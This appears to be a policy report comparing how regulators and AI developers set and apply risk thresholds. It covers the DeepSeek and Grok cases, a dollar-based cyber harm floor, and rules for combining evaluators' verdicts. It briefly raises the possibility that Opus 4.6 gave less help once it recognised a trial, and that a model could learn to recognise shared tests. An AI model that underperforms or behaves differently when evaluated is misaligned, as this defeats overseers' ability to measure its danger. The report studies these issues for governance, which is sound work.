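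A written threshold doesn't fully determine how a model is released either. OpenAI released two models in different ways, even though it treated both as High for cyber under the same framework. It began GPT-5.6's release with a limited preview for trusted partners. OpenAI says it did this at the US government's request, which supports the reports of a restricted launch in the summer.

### Five governments and the DeepSeek app

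DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the most downloaded apps in the world in January 2025. Within three weeks, authorities in five places had acted.

| Place | Date in 2025 | Legal basis | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 29 January | EU data protection law (GDPR) | The Data Protection Commission asked DeepSeek how it handled Irish users' data |
| Italy | 30 January | GDPR | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data |
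| Taiwan | 31 January | Government information-security rules | The digital ministry told public bodies not to use DeepSeek |
| Australia | 4 February | Protective Security Policy Framework | The Home Affairs department ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek from government systems and devices |
| South Korea | 15 February | Personal Information Protection Act | DeepSeek suspended new downloads on the privacy regulator's advice |

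None of the five countries based its action on what the model could do. Italy, Ireland and South Korea were concerned about what happened to users' personal data, while Taiwan and Australia were concerned about official information reaching China. All five measures addressed the service that DeepSeek ran. People could still download the weights of its R1 model and run it on their own computers without sending any data to DeepSeek.

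Taiwan and Australia did not ban the public from using DeepSeek, because the rules they applied cover only how the state protects its own information. A person in Sydney could therefore have the app on a private phone but not on a government one. This is consistent, because a civil servant's questions may reveal a negotiating position, and a government can decide what its own staff install without deciding for everyone else.

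The different responses in Italy and Ireland are harder to explain, since their regulators apply the same law and had the same powers. DeepSeek had no office in the EU at the time, so no single national regulator was in charge of the case. The main difference seems to have been what each regulator knew. The Italian authority had already asked DeepSeek about its data practices, and the company had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found this wholly inadequate and issued its order. The Irish regulator had only just sent its questions.

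South Korea chose something in between. People who already had the app could keep using it, but no one else could download it from the Korean app stores until DeepSeek complied with the country's privacy law. Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they were suspended.

### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI and built into X, Elon Musk's social media platform. On 31 December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites estimates that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X in nine days. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

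| Place | Date in 2026 | Legal basis | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | Rules for online service providers | Blocked access to Grok |
| Malaysia | 11 January | Communications and Multimedia Act | Blocked access to Grok |
| UK | 12 January | Online Safety Act | Ofcom, the media regulator, opened an investigation into X |
| California | 14 January | State laws on sexual images and unfair competition | The attorney general opened an investigation, and two days later ordered xAI to stop |
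| EU | 26 January | Digital Services Act | The European Commission opened an investigation into X |

Most thresholds for frontier AI were irrelevant here, because developers' frameworks and California's SB 53 focus on catastrophes. The state's attorney general had to rely on other laws, even though California had just passed SB 53, one of the world's few statutes on frontier models.

In mid-January, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the change did not seem to cover every version of Grok and relied partly on geoblocking, which restricts features based on the user's location. On the morning of 15 January, users in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear.

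Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X had promised or introduced safeguards. The European and British investigations have taken much longer. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself. According to Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let X respond before it can rule. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

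Ofcom's rules on such images also became tougher during the investigation. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. On 14 October, it announced that the X investigation had reached the stage of deciding whether the company had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also cites Reuters for findings that Grok was still making sexualised images of people on request, even when users said the subjects had not consented.

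In early January, the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December, 311 days after it began. A new EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that week. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban was the best answer when the Commission had yet to enforce the old rules.

### Which differences are errors

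One way to tell a legitimate difference from an error is to ask whether two institutions would still act differently with the same facts, the same powers and enough time. Australia's Home Affairs department and Italy's privacy regulator would, because they have different jobs. A difference in mandate doesn't need correcting, but it should be clearly labelled so that the public doesn't mistake a rule about office phones for a judgment about a model.

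Institutions sometimes have equally good reasons to measure different things. But Anthropic's policy omitted hacking ability, which the company then treated as a reason to withhold Mythos Preview. The omission was an error, even though the decision to withhold the model was cautious. Such gaps are easier to leave open when there are no shared criteria. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody has published a single authoritative set of thresholds for severe risk, although governments made this a goal at the Seoul summit.

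Disagreement about where to set the threshold explains little of the difference in responses to Grok. No regulator argued that some number of sexual images of children was tolerable. Countries do differ on sexual images of consenting adults. Indonesia bans pornography, while Britain allows it behind age checks. X also varied what Grok would do to pictures of real people according to local law, which makes sense only if the user and the victim live under the same law. The Media Leader points out that paying users in a permissive country could in theory still make images of people in a strict one. A company usually can't tell where the person in a photograph lives, so it would be more sensible to restrict non-consensual images everywhere.

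Evidence explains the gap between Italy and Ireland, at least in the first days. It was reasonable for Ireland to ask before acting, and such a difference should shrink once both regulators have the same answers. In the EU's Grok case, the evidence was missing for a worse reason. X has to assess its service's risks every year, but Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports had mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

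Under the same law, the platform must send the Commission a special risk assessment before it introduces a feature with a critical impact on its risks. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) lists X's compliance with this duty among the questions under investigation. The duty is in effect an alert threshold, but the company judges first whether a feature has crossed it. If X can decide that Grok is outside the assessment, the Commission never receives the alert. The Commission therefore needs to settle what counts as part of the service, whether or not it fines X.

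Legal powers differed too. Indonesia and Malaysia could block a service directly, while Ofcom would have to ask a court. That is a legitimate safeguard, because blocking a large platform also silences millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Gaps in what the law covers are harder to defend. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that current law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots. If two chatbots produced the same illegal image, Ofcom might have full powers over only the one attached to a social network.

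EU law can also reduce the number of authorities able to act. When the Commission opened its case, national regulators lost their powers under the Digital Services Act over the same matter, as HuffPost Greece's *Νέα έρευνα της Κομισιόν για το X και το Grok* explains. This prevents the 27 member states from reaching separate verdicts on one platform, but they all have to wait for the Commission.

The differences in speed were partly justified, because a temporary block needs less proof than a large fine and a company should have time to answer a serious accusation. But delay mattered a great deal in this case, because Grok was publishing an estimated 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. The Commission can impose interim measures if a company doesn't make meaningful changes, and a British court can order interim restrictions. X's changes in January gave both authorities some reason to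 hold off, but a much weaker one if Grok was still producing the images months later.

### The pressure on strict developers

The difference between a strict developer and a lenient one can shrink because the strict one relaxes its threshold. Anterola and colleagues argue that a developer with a weak or unverifiable threshold puts pressure on its rivals to match it. For example, a customer who wants help with security software may leave a company whose model refuses too often for one whose model doesn't.

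Some developers have allowed for this in their own frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the overall risk has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to it. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, which could apply even when a rival was only about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that if it relaxed its own safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

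Google DeepMind's framework also states that its measures will protect society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection. This is true, but it becomes a problem if a company uses it to justify doing less.

The marginal-risk argument partly supports these clauses. Suppose a model called Elm blocks 99% of harmful requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 80%. Criminals will mostly use the rival's model, so Elm's developer can lower its own rate to 85% without adding much harm and still block more than the rival. But if the rival then improves to 99%, criminals will switch to Elm, which now answers 15 harmful requests in every 100 instead of one. The clauses should therefore expire when the rival strengthens its safeguards or withdraws its model.

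*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that competition would probably undermine companies' commitments even if they were perfectly specified. Mythos Preview counts somewhat against this, since Anthropic limited the release of its best model while competing with OpenAI, though no rule required it to. But one decision is not much evidence, and a company may find it easier to hold back when it is ahead.

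### When one release is enough

For some harms, the most lenient decision determines the outcome. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other developers can't undo the release by keeping similar models private. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed such situations in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Suppose five laboratories can each release the same dangerous capability, and all five want to do what is best for the world. A release would do more harm than good, but each laboratory judges this independently and has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one releases. The most optimistic laboratory determines whether the capability is released, and a larger group is likely to include a more optimistic laboratory.

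To bring the total risk back to 10%, each laboratory would have to reduce its own chance of a mistaken release to about 2.1%. It could do this by requiring the estimated net benefit to exceed a threshold above zero. Suppose the release would do a net $1 billion of harm, and the laboratories' estimates follow a bell curve centered on that figure. If each has a 10% chance of estimating a net benefit, it should release only when it estimates a net benefit of at least $590 million. A laboratory that considers only its own estimate will therefore set its threshold too low, even if its test is as good as everyone else's.

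The 41% figure holds only if the laboratories' errors are independent. If all five relied on one test and made the same mistake, the chance would be 10%. Real laboratories share many methods and read each other's results, so the true figure would probably be between 10% and 41%.

Some restrictions are less effective when other institutions don't adopt them. An Italian order against the DeepSeek app can protect Italians' data whatever Ireland does, but restricting Grok's images in one country would not have stopped users in a more permissive country from making images of people anywhere. The hacking models are an intermediate case, because Anthropic's restrictions kept attackers from using Mythos Preview but not from using a similarly capable model that another company had released to the public.

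The same arithmetic can also lead to too much caution. If five agencies could each block a system worldwide, and each independently blocked 10% of safe systems by mistake, together they would block 41% of them. The American directive of June 2026 showed how one government might block a system worldwide when it led Anthropic to disable two models for customers everywhere.

### The case for letting rules differ

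Institutions checking for danger catch more of it when their errors are independent. If two evaluators each detect 80% of dangerous models and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of dangerous models will get past both. A second evaluator that copied the first one's test would miss the same 20%. However, independent evaluators also produce more false alarms between them. If each wrongly flags 40% of safe models, 64% of safe models will be flagged by at least one of them, which is easier to accept for alerts than for restrictions.

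Separate institutions are also harder to pressure at once. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge to a €120 million fine from the Commission. The fine was for other breaches, including misleading verification badges, but Vergnolle describes strong American pressure on the EU to enforce its digital rules less. If the Commission were the world's only platform regulator, a successful campaign against it would end the Grok investigation everywhere. Because Ofcom is a separate regulator, it could still rule against X.

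People in different countries also have different values, and a common rule would override some of those values. Taiwan has more reason than most countries to worry about official information reaching Beijing. Under the cost-ratio rule, a government that would suffer more from a missed danger should act on weaker evidence. Indonesia's restrictions on adult pornography are likewise for Indonesians to debate. This defence of differing rules is strongest when the people who live under a rule also bear most of its effects. It does not give a country the right to host a service that produces sexual images of other countries' citizens.

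Regulators can also learn from each other's rules. South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app but let existing users keep using it, and the app returned to stores after DeepSeek made changes. Other regulators might prefer this approach to a full block, though a single case can't show that it would work on a less cooperative company. The Grok case is less instructive. X tightened its safeguards within days of the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks, but Ofcom and California had opened investigations the same week, so nobody can say which of these actions persuaded the company. To learn more from the next case, regulators would need to record when each measure began and use the same method to count harmful images before and after it.

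## Translating different thresholds into a common floor

Institutions could keep many of their different rules and still agree on a common floor, which is a minimum threshold that they all measure the same way. Each could set a stricter threshold but not a more lenient one.

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed how to set such floors, in a project of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. For cyberattacks, they estimate harm in dollars and suggest a test that evaluators can already run. For biological weapons, they conclude that the necessary evidence doesn't exist yet. They can't estimate the harm from automated AI research, so they propose a limit on the pace of progress.

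### Turning capabilities into expected harm

One company defines its cyber threshold in terms of removing bottlenecks and another in terms of severe added harm, so an outsider can't easily tell which is stricter. Anterola and colleagues try to put such thresholds on one scale by estimating expected harm. For each route of attack, such as ransomware or email fraud, they multiply the number of attempts a year (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm per success (H).

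A model can increase the number of attempts, their chance of success or both. The harm it adds is the total over all routes with the model, less the total without it, adjusted for how easily attackers can get access:

added harm = Σ s × (N₁P₁H − N₀P₀H)

N₀ and P₀ describe the world without the model, and N₁ and P₁ describe a world in which anyone can use it through a public interface. The exposure factor, s, is 1 for that kind of release, lower for a more restricted release, and higher for downloadable weights. It can also differ between routes, because vetting customers keeps out petty criminals more easily than intelligence services.

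The exposure factor is the most useful part of the method. A capability test gives a model the same score however its developer releases it, but the harm the model does depends heavily on who can use it.

### The $67.9 billion estimate

Anterola and colleagues work through the example of a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview that is available to everyone. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and divide that cost among ten routes. For each route, they then choose a number of extra attempts and a success rate for those attempts.

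The estimate for ransomware against large companies assumes 50,000 attempts a year without the model and 10% more with it. It also assumes a 60% success rate, because Mythos Preview fully completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs when AISI tested it. The added harm is 5,000 extra attempts × 0.6 × $4 million per successful attack, or $12 billion a year.

| Attack route | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
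|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller companies | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft from large companies | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
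| Four routes for the most skilled attackers | About 160 | 0.1% to 1% | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |

The total is $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion as a limit, which is the property damage figure in California's SB 53. To stay under it, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

They also estimate how much harm the same model would add under other release conditions. The table's last column shows the results if cybercrime costs as little as $100 billion or as much as $1 trillion a year.

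| Release condition | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 200% | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Public interface | 100% | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 45% to 60% | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.1% to 9% | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
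| Internal use | Almost none | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

On these figures, safety filters leave exposure about 40 times too high. Vetting customers would reduce it enough, but only if vetting works as well as assumed. To check that, an auditor would need to know how often people pass with false identities, how often criminals take over legitimate accounts and how well the developer protects the model weights. No public body can currently demand such an audit to enforce a shared floor. SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework, so Anterola and colleagues suggest enforcing a floor through the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to SB 53.

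The factor of two for downloadable weights is a guess, although there are good reasons to set it above one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. The release is also permanent, which a yearly figure can't show. On this estimate, a public model that its developer withdrew after six months would have added about $34 billion of harm, while downloaded copies could add $135.8 billion every year for as long as criminals found them useful.

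### How far to trust the figures

Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, and they say nobody should use the results for release decisions without independent checks. They adjusted the ten routes to add up to $500 billion, so the breakdown is not evidence of which crimes matter most. The exposure factors don't come from measurements either.

Every result depends on the estimated cost of cybercrime. If that cost is $100 billion, the developer would have to reduce exposure to 7.4% of the public level; if it is $1 trillion, to 0.74%. The 1.5% target is therefore much less precise than it looks. But public access adds at least $13.6 billion across this whole range, so it exceeds the limit even if the exact cost is unknown.

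The 60% success rate for attacks on large companies is also doubtful, because real attackers, unlike models on The Last Ones, must first get into the network and may then face active defenders. Anterola and colleagues also calculate the success rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, which gives 8.4%. They took those chances from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, whose worked example for ransomware against small businesses has a success rate of 6.4%. Using 8.4% instead of 60% would lower the total only to about $52 billion, because most of the harm comes from other routes.

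Some omissions make the estimate too low. The general formula includes the extra success of existing criminals who start using the model, but the worked example counts only new attempts. If everyone already using the first six routes in the table adopted the model and achieved its assumed success rates, the added harm would be about $164 billion. Limiting access to vetted customers would then leave about $0.8 billion of added harm, or $1.6 billion, which is over the limit, if cybercrime costs $1 trillion. Autonomous models might also make far more attempts than human criminals have time for.

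The estimate is too high because it leaves out defensive uses, such as companies using the same model to find their own flaws and detect intrusions. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm from phishing, malware, email fraud and attacks on smaller companies, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If it cancelled all of that harm, $18.25 billion would remain, and exposure would have to fall only to about 5.5%.

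That calculation assumes the release condition doesn't affect defence, but a model restricted to a few customers also helps fewer defenders. A complete estimate would need exposure factors for defenders as well as attackers. It might then support a wider release, especially if careful vetting excluded small businesses and volunteer programmers.

The comparison with SB 53 is the weakest part of the calculation. The law's $1 billion refers to damage from a single incident, while the estimate adds up millions of mostly small crimes over a year. Only two of the ten routes cause more than $1 billion in harm per success on average. Under the paper's inputs, the model would cause one extra success on those two routes about every 380 years. Attacks on widely used software suppliers average $500 million, so some might also exceed $1 billion, and the inputs imply one extra successful attack of this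 kind about every three years. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and call the $1 billion an order-of-magnitude reference. But lawmakers could reasonably tolerate more than $1 billion a year in small losses and still want to prevent a single billion-dollar disaster.

Ziosi and colleagues warn against "premature closure around simplified risk scores", and the $67.9 billion estimate could easily become one. It is more useful for comparing release conditions and deciding which safeguards to measure next.

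### A trigger based on The Last Ones

The proposed trigger for cyberattacks is a model's rate of completing The Last Ones, not the dollar estimate. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards if that rate was distinguishable from zero. Testers would allow 100 million tokens per run, use the same software tools for every model and fix the number of runs in advance. Anterola and colleagues argue that a line between no completions and some would be harder to dispute than a particular success rate.

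The trigger is separate from the harm model, so an error in the harm model wouldn't invalidate it, but the harm model also gives it little support. By the paper's estimates, an AI model that never completed The Last Ones would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year under public access. That is about 50 times the harm limit, yet the AI model wouldn't reach the trigger because that range doesn't test phishing or email fraud. Either the estimates for ordinary crime are much too high, or the floor leaves out most of the danger it is meant to limit.

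Anterola and colleagues treat a rate as distinguishable from zero if the lower limit of its Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a success rate, is above zero. For a 95% interval, this limit is the true rate at which testers would have a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many successes as they did. After one success in n runs, the limit is 1 − 0.975^(1/n), which is above zero for any n, so a single lucky run is still enough to make the rate count as distinguishable from zero.

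In July 2026, the British and American testing centres examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release for download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test of turning known flaws into working attacks, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the leading models did so in about half of the tasks. Under the proposed rule, the single completion would put Kimi K3 over the same floor as Mythos Preview.

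If the lower limit had to exceed 5%, a model would need at least three successes in ten runs, or five in 30. The table shows the chance that a model would cross the floor under each rule, assuming independent runs.

| Model's true success rate | At least 1 success in 10 runs | At least 3 in 10 | At least 5 in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% | 18% |
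| 20% | 89% | 32% | 74% |
| 40% | 99% | 83% | Over 99% |

Almost no models with very low success rates would meet a threshold of three successes in ten, but two-thirds of the models that succeed one time in five would also miss it. With 30 runs, evaluators would catch most of those models with few false alarms. AISI puts the cost of a full run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so 30 runs would cost about $2,550.

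The right rule also depends on what happens when a model crosses the floor. Anterola and colleagues write that a model over the floor "triggers enhanced safeguards", but they also follow Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung in saying that the floor should inform capability thresholds instead of deciding releases directly. One success is a reasonable threshold for an alert, and evaluators could respond with 20 more runs. For a restriction, they should normally require the lower limit to be above 5%. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the single-success rule might be justified even for a restriction, because nobody can reverse publication after further tests.

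The Last Ones also became less informative within months. By the time the testing centres updated their Kimi K3 assessment in August, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. A floor doesn't have to distinguish between the strongest models, but if almost every new model crosses it, crossing it does little to identify which models need the most protection.

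Anterola and colleagues anticipate this by proposing higher levels for models that find unknown flaws and for those that break into hardened targets without help. They suggest testing the ability to find and exploit flaws with a benchmark of 1,507 tasks on real software, on which the best published success rate was about 20%. They don't name a test for hardened targets, but Zero Energy is a plausible candidate. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest range to date. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, so the 100-million-token budget could probably work there too.

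### Why there is no biological floor

The same formula could apply to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars. For cyberattacks, researchers can compare their estimates with crime reports, records of security breaches and simulated attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts have no comparable record for checking even careful estimates of the number of attempts, their chance of success or the resulting harm.

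Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. Leading models score close to the maximum on some tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show improvement. On a harder virology test, the models score about 52%, while experts average about 22%. But making a biological weapon also requires materials and practical skill, and a model that gives excellent written answers may not help a person much in a laboratory. Anterola and colleagues found no single test that covers the whole process, leaves room for higher scores and has been validated across companies.

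Anthropic's trials, which compare people working with and without a model, come closest. Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just below the 2-fold increase that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the published figures have no confidence intervals, so the differences may be due to chance. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the trial and given less help than it could. Other companies can't repeat the trials to check either explanation.

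The companies word their thresholds for helping novices similarly, but similar wording is a poor substitute for a test. In its Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed Anthropic's version of this threshold. It also acknowledged that many models already met its higher threshold, for novel weapons, if that threshold was read literally.

Anterola and colleagues therefore only describe what a future floor might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage, and many computer simulations would combine their estimates. A model would cross the floor if the 90th percentile of the estimated improvement exceeded a set level, such as a doubling. The improvement would also have to come mainly from the practical stages, where people most often fail, rather than from better information.

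The last condition doesn't follow from their formula. Suppose a project has an informational stage that 20% of people pass and a practical stage that 1% pass, so 0.2% complete both. If a model raises the informational pass rate to 80%, the overall chance rises fourfold, to 0.8%. Raising the practical pass rate to 4% instead would have the same effect. The practical stage deserves more attention in future because it has more room to improve, but a fourfold increase that has already happened should still count.

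The use of the 90th percentile also needs a clearer justification. Read literally, a model crosses the floor if a tenth of the simulations show more than a doubling, so greater uncertainty can put a model above the floor. The cyber floor uses a lower confidence limit, so greater uncertainty would have the opposite effect if that floor had a meaningful minimum rate. A more cautious rule may be right for a danger that could kill far more people, but anyone adopting both floors should be open about making that choice.

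Even a working version would leave out some attacks that SB 53 already treats as catastrophic. The law covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths, while Anterola and colleagues mainly consider mass-casualty attacks. They do not convert deaths into dollars, because that would add another disputed figure. Ziosi and colleagues support this choice, noting that risk managers should express different risks on comparable scales but needn't combine them into a single value.

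### A floor on the pace of AI research

Automated AI research has no historical record either, and it could do harm in so many indirect ways that Anterola and colleagues don't try to estimate the harm. They look for a threshold that the leading companies have already accepted in some form. Anthropic's April 2026 policy refers to a doubling of the pace of progress, measured over a year. OpenAI's refers to five times the 2024 pace for "several months", and Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating". They propose as the floor a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

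The three-month figure comes from comparing how far each threshold would put a company ahead of the trend. Let r₀ be the normal progress in a year. At twice the normal pace, a company gains an extra 2r₀ − r₀ = r₀ in a year. At five times the normal pace for m months, it gains an extra (5r₀ − r₀) × m/12 = r₀m/3. The two gains are equal when m = 3, which puts the company a year ahead of the trend in both cases. This assumes that the normal pace was the same in the companies' different reference periods.

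To measure progress, Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and can add harder ones as models improve. They divide the rise in a company's score between two of its leading models by the time between their releases, and compare the result with the company's earlier trend. If C is a model's score and t its release date, a company has crossed the floor when:

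(C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old) ≥ 5r₀, with at least three months between the models

The reference period has to stay fixed. If evaluators kept updating the trend to include recent progress, a steady acceleration would raise r₀ as well and might never count as a crossing.

Anterola and colleagues test the rule on Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. The 16-point increase is equivalent to 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the floor. These figures are approximate because Anterola and colleagues read the scores from a graph and calculated the trend from only two models.

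A pace of 2.7 times the trend is well above Anthropic's doubling, although Anthropic also requires that AI plausibly caused much of the increase. This gap is normal for a common floor, since the strictest company's own rule should apply first. But this floor is set very low. A company that progressed at four times the normal pace for five years would be 15 years ahead of the trend without crossing the floor.

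Anterola and colleagues treat two thresholds as equivalent when both put a company one year ahead of the trend, so they could improve the floor by measuring that lead directly. A company would cross the floor if it gained a year of extra progress within any 12 months. This would take three months at five times the normal pace, four months at four times, six months at three times, or 12 months at twice the pace. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic gained about 10 points more than the trend predicted, equivalent to about seven months of extra progress. That is more than halfway to the revised floor, but Anthropic would not have crossed it either.

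Under both versions, a company can lower the measured pace of improvement by delaying a release. Suppose a model scores 30.1 points more than one released 134 days earlier, just enough to cross the five-times floor. If the company delays the release by 60 days, the measured pace falls to about 3.5 times the trend, even though its staff have had the model all along. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company, which auditors might have to verify.

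Another difficulty is that a company may progress faster because it bought more chips, not because its models did the research. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether spending on computation also jumped and whether models were improving unusually fast at research tasks. They argue that faster progress may justify extra precautions whatever its cause, because defenders would still have less time to prepare for each new model. This seems right for an alert, but restricting automated research would do little to slow a company whose progress came from training larger models.

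The main objection is that a company crosses the floor only after its research has sped up. A new model's score reflects research done before that model existed, so by the time the scores show five times the normal pace, the company has already made 15 months of progress in three and has a better model to speed up the next stage. If officials took two months to respond, the company could make another ten months of progress at the same pace.

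Anterola and colleagues call this feature conservative and see it as a reason for every company to accept the floor. But they combined the companies' thresholds into the least demanding version, which dropped the forward-looking parts. Anthropic's threshold applies if the company observes or expects a doubling. OpenAI's also includes a superhuman research agent as a "leading indicator", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The proposed floor keeps only the fivefold pace. Companies could accept that as the minimum for a restriction and still agree on an earlier alert, triggered, for example, by a model that completes research projects with little human help.

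## Ways for institutions to reconcile their alerts

Institutions can adopt a common minimum threshold only if they agree on what to measure and where to set the minimum. If they don't agree, they can still decide in advance what to do when one of them raises an alarm about a model and another doesn't.

### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose three independent bodies test every new model. Each misses 20% of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of the safe ones. If any one of them can block a release, only 0.8% of dangerous models get through (0.2³), because all three bodies would have to miss them. But about 27% of safe models are also blocked (1 − 0.9³), because a single false alarm is enough to stop a release.

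If two of the three bodies must agree that a model is dangerous, a dangerous model gets through when at least two of them miss it. The chance of that is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three may block | 0.8% | 27% |
| Two of three must agree | 10% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 49% | 0.1% |

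A majority rule is better than a single body at avoiding both kinds of mistake. Each of the other two rules is very good at avoiding one kind and bad at avoiding the other, so the choice depends on how the institution weighs the two mistakes.

Suppose again that 5% of new models are dangerous. Among 1,000 models, switching from majority voting to letting any one institution block a model would stop about five additional dangerous models and block about 231 additional safe ones. The switch is worthwhile only if a missed danger is at least 48 times as bad as a needless restriction. The biosecurity agency in the earlier example, which put the ratio at 99, should therefore let any one institution block, while the trade ministry, which put it at four, should prefer a majority. Requiring unanimity to block would suit only an institution that considered the two mistakes almost equally bad.

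The agency and the ministry can use different rules. The three bodies could publish their verdicts, and each institution could apply its own threshold to the number of alarms.

| Bodies that raise an alarm | Models per 1,000 (approximate) | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 693 | 0.06% |
| One | 236 | 2% |
| Two | 45 | 43% |
| Three | 27 | 96% |

The biosecurity agency, with a threshold of 1%, would restrict a model after one alarm, while the ministry, with a threshold of 20%, would wait for two. They would still disagree about the 236 models that set off a single alarm, but anyone could see that they disagreed about values. A single alarm could also lead to further testing.

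### What shared tests do to the figures

All of these figures assume that the three bodies make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on one test result, every rule would do exactly as well as a single body.

Real institutions fall somewhere between fully shared and fully independent testing. Suppose the three bodies rely on a shared result for half of the models and test the other half independently. An "any one may block" rule would then miss about 10% of dangerous models, 13 times as many as with fully independent testing, and still block 19% of safe ones. A majority rule would miss 15% of dangerous models and block 6% of safe ones.

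A shared test makes institutions' verdicts comparable, but if a model has learned to recognise the test, all the institutions could get misleading results at once. Each institution could reduce this risk and keep some comparability by running the shared test and at least one of its own. Institutions should also publish which tests each verdict relied on, so that nobody counts the same result more than once.

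### How common scales worked for volcanoes and influenza

In 2006, the US Geological Survey replaced its volcano observatories' separate alert practices with one national system. It has four levels for people on the ground (Normal, Advisory, Watch and Warning) and four colours for aircraft, from green to red.

A common scale suits aviation well. In December 1989, a KLM airliner lost power in all four engines after flying into ash from Redoubt, a volcano in Alaska. A crew crossing the Pacific may pass many volcanoes and mainly needs to know whether there is ash in the air, so each alert colour should mean the same thing at every volcano.

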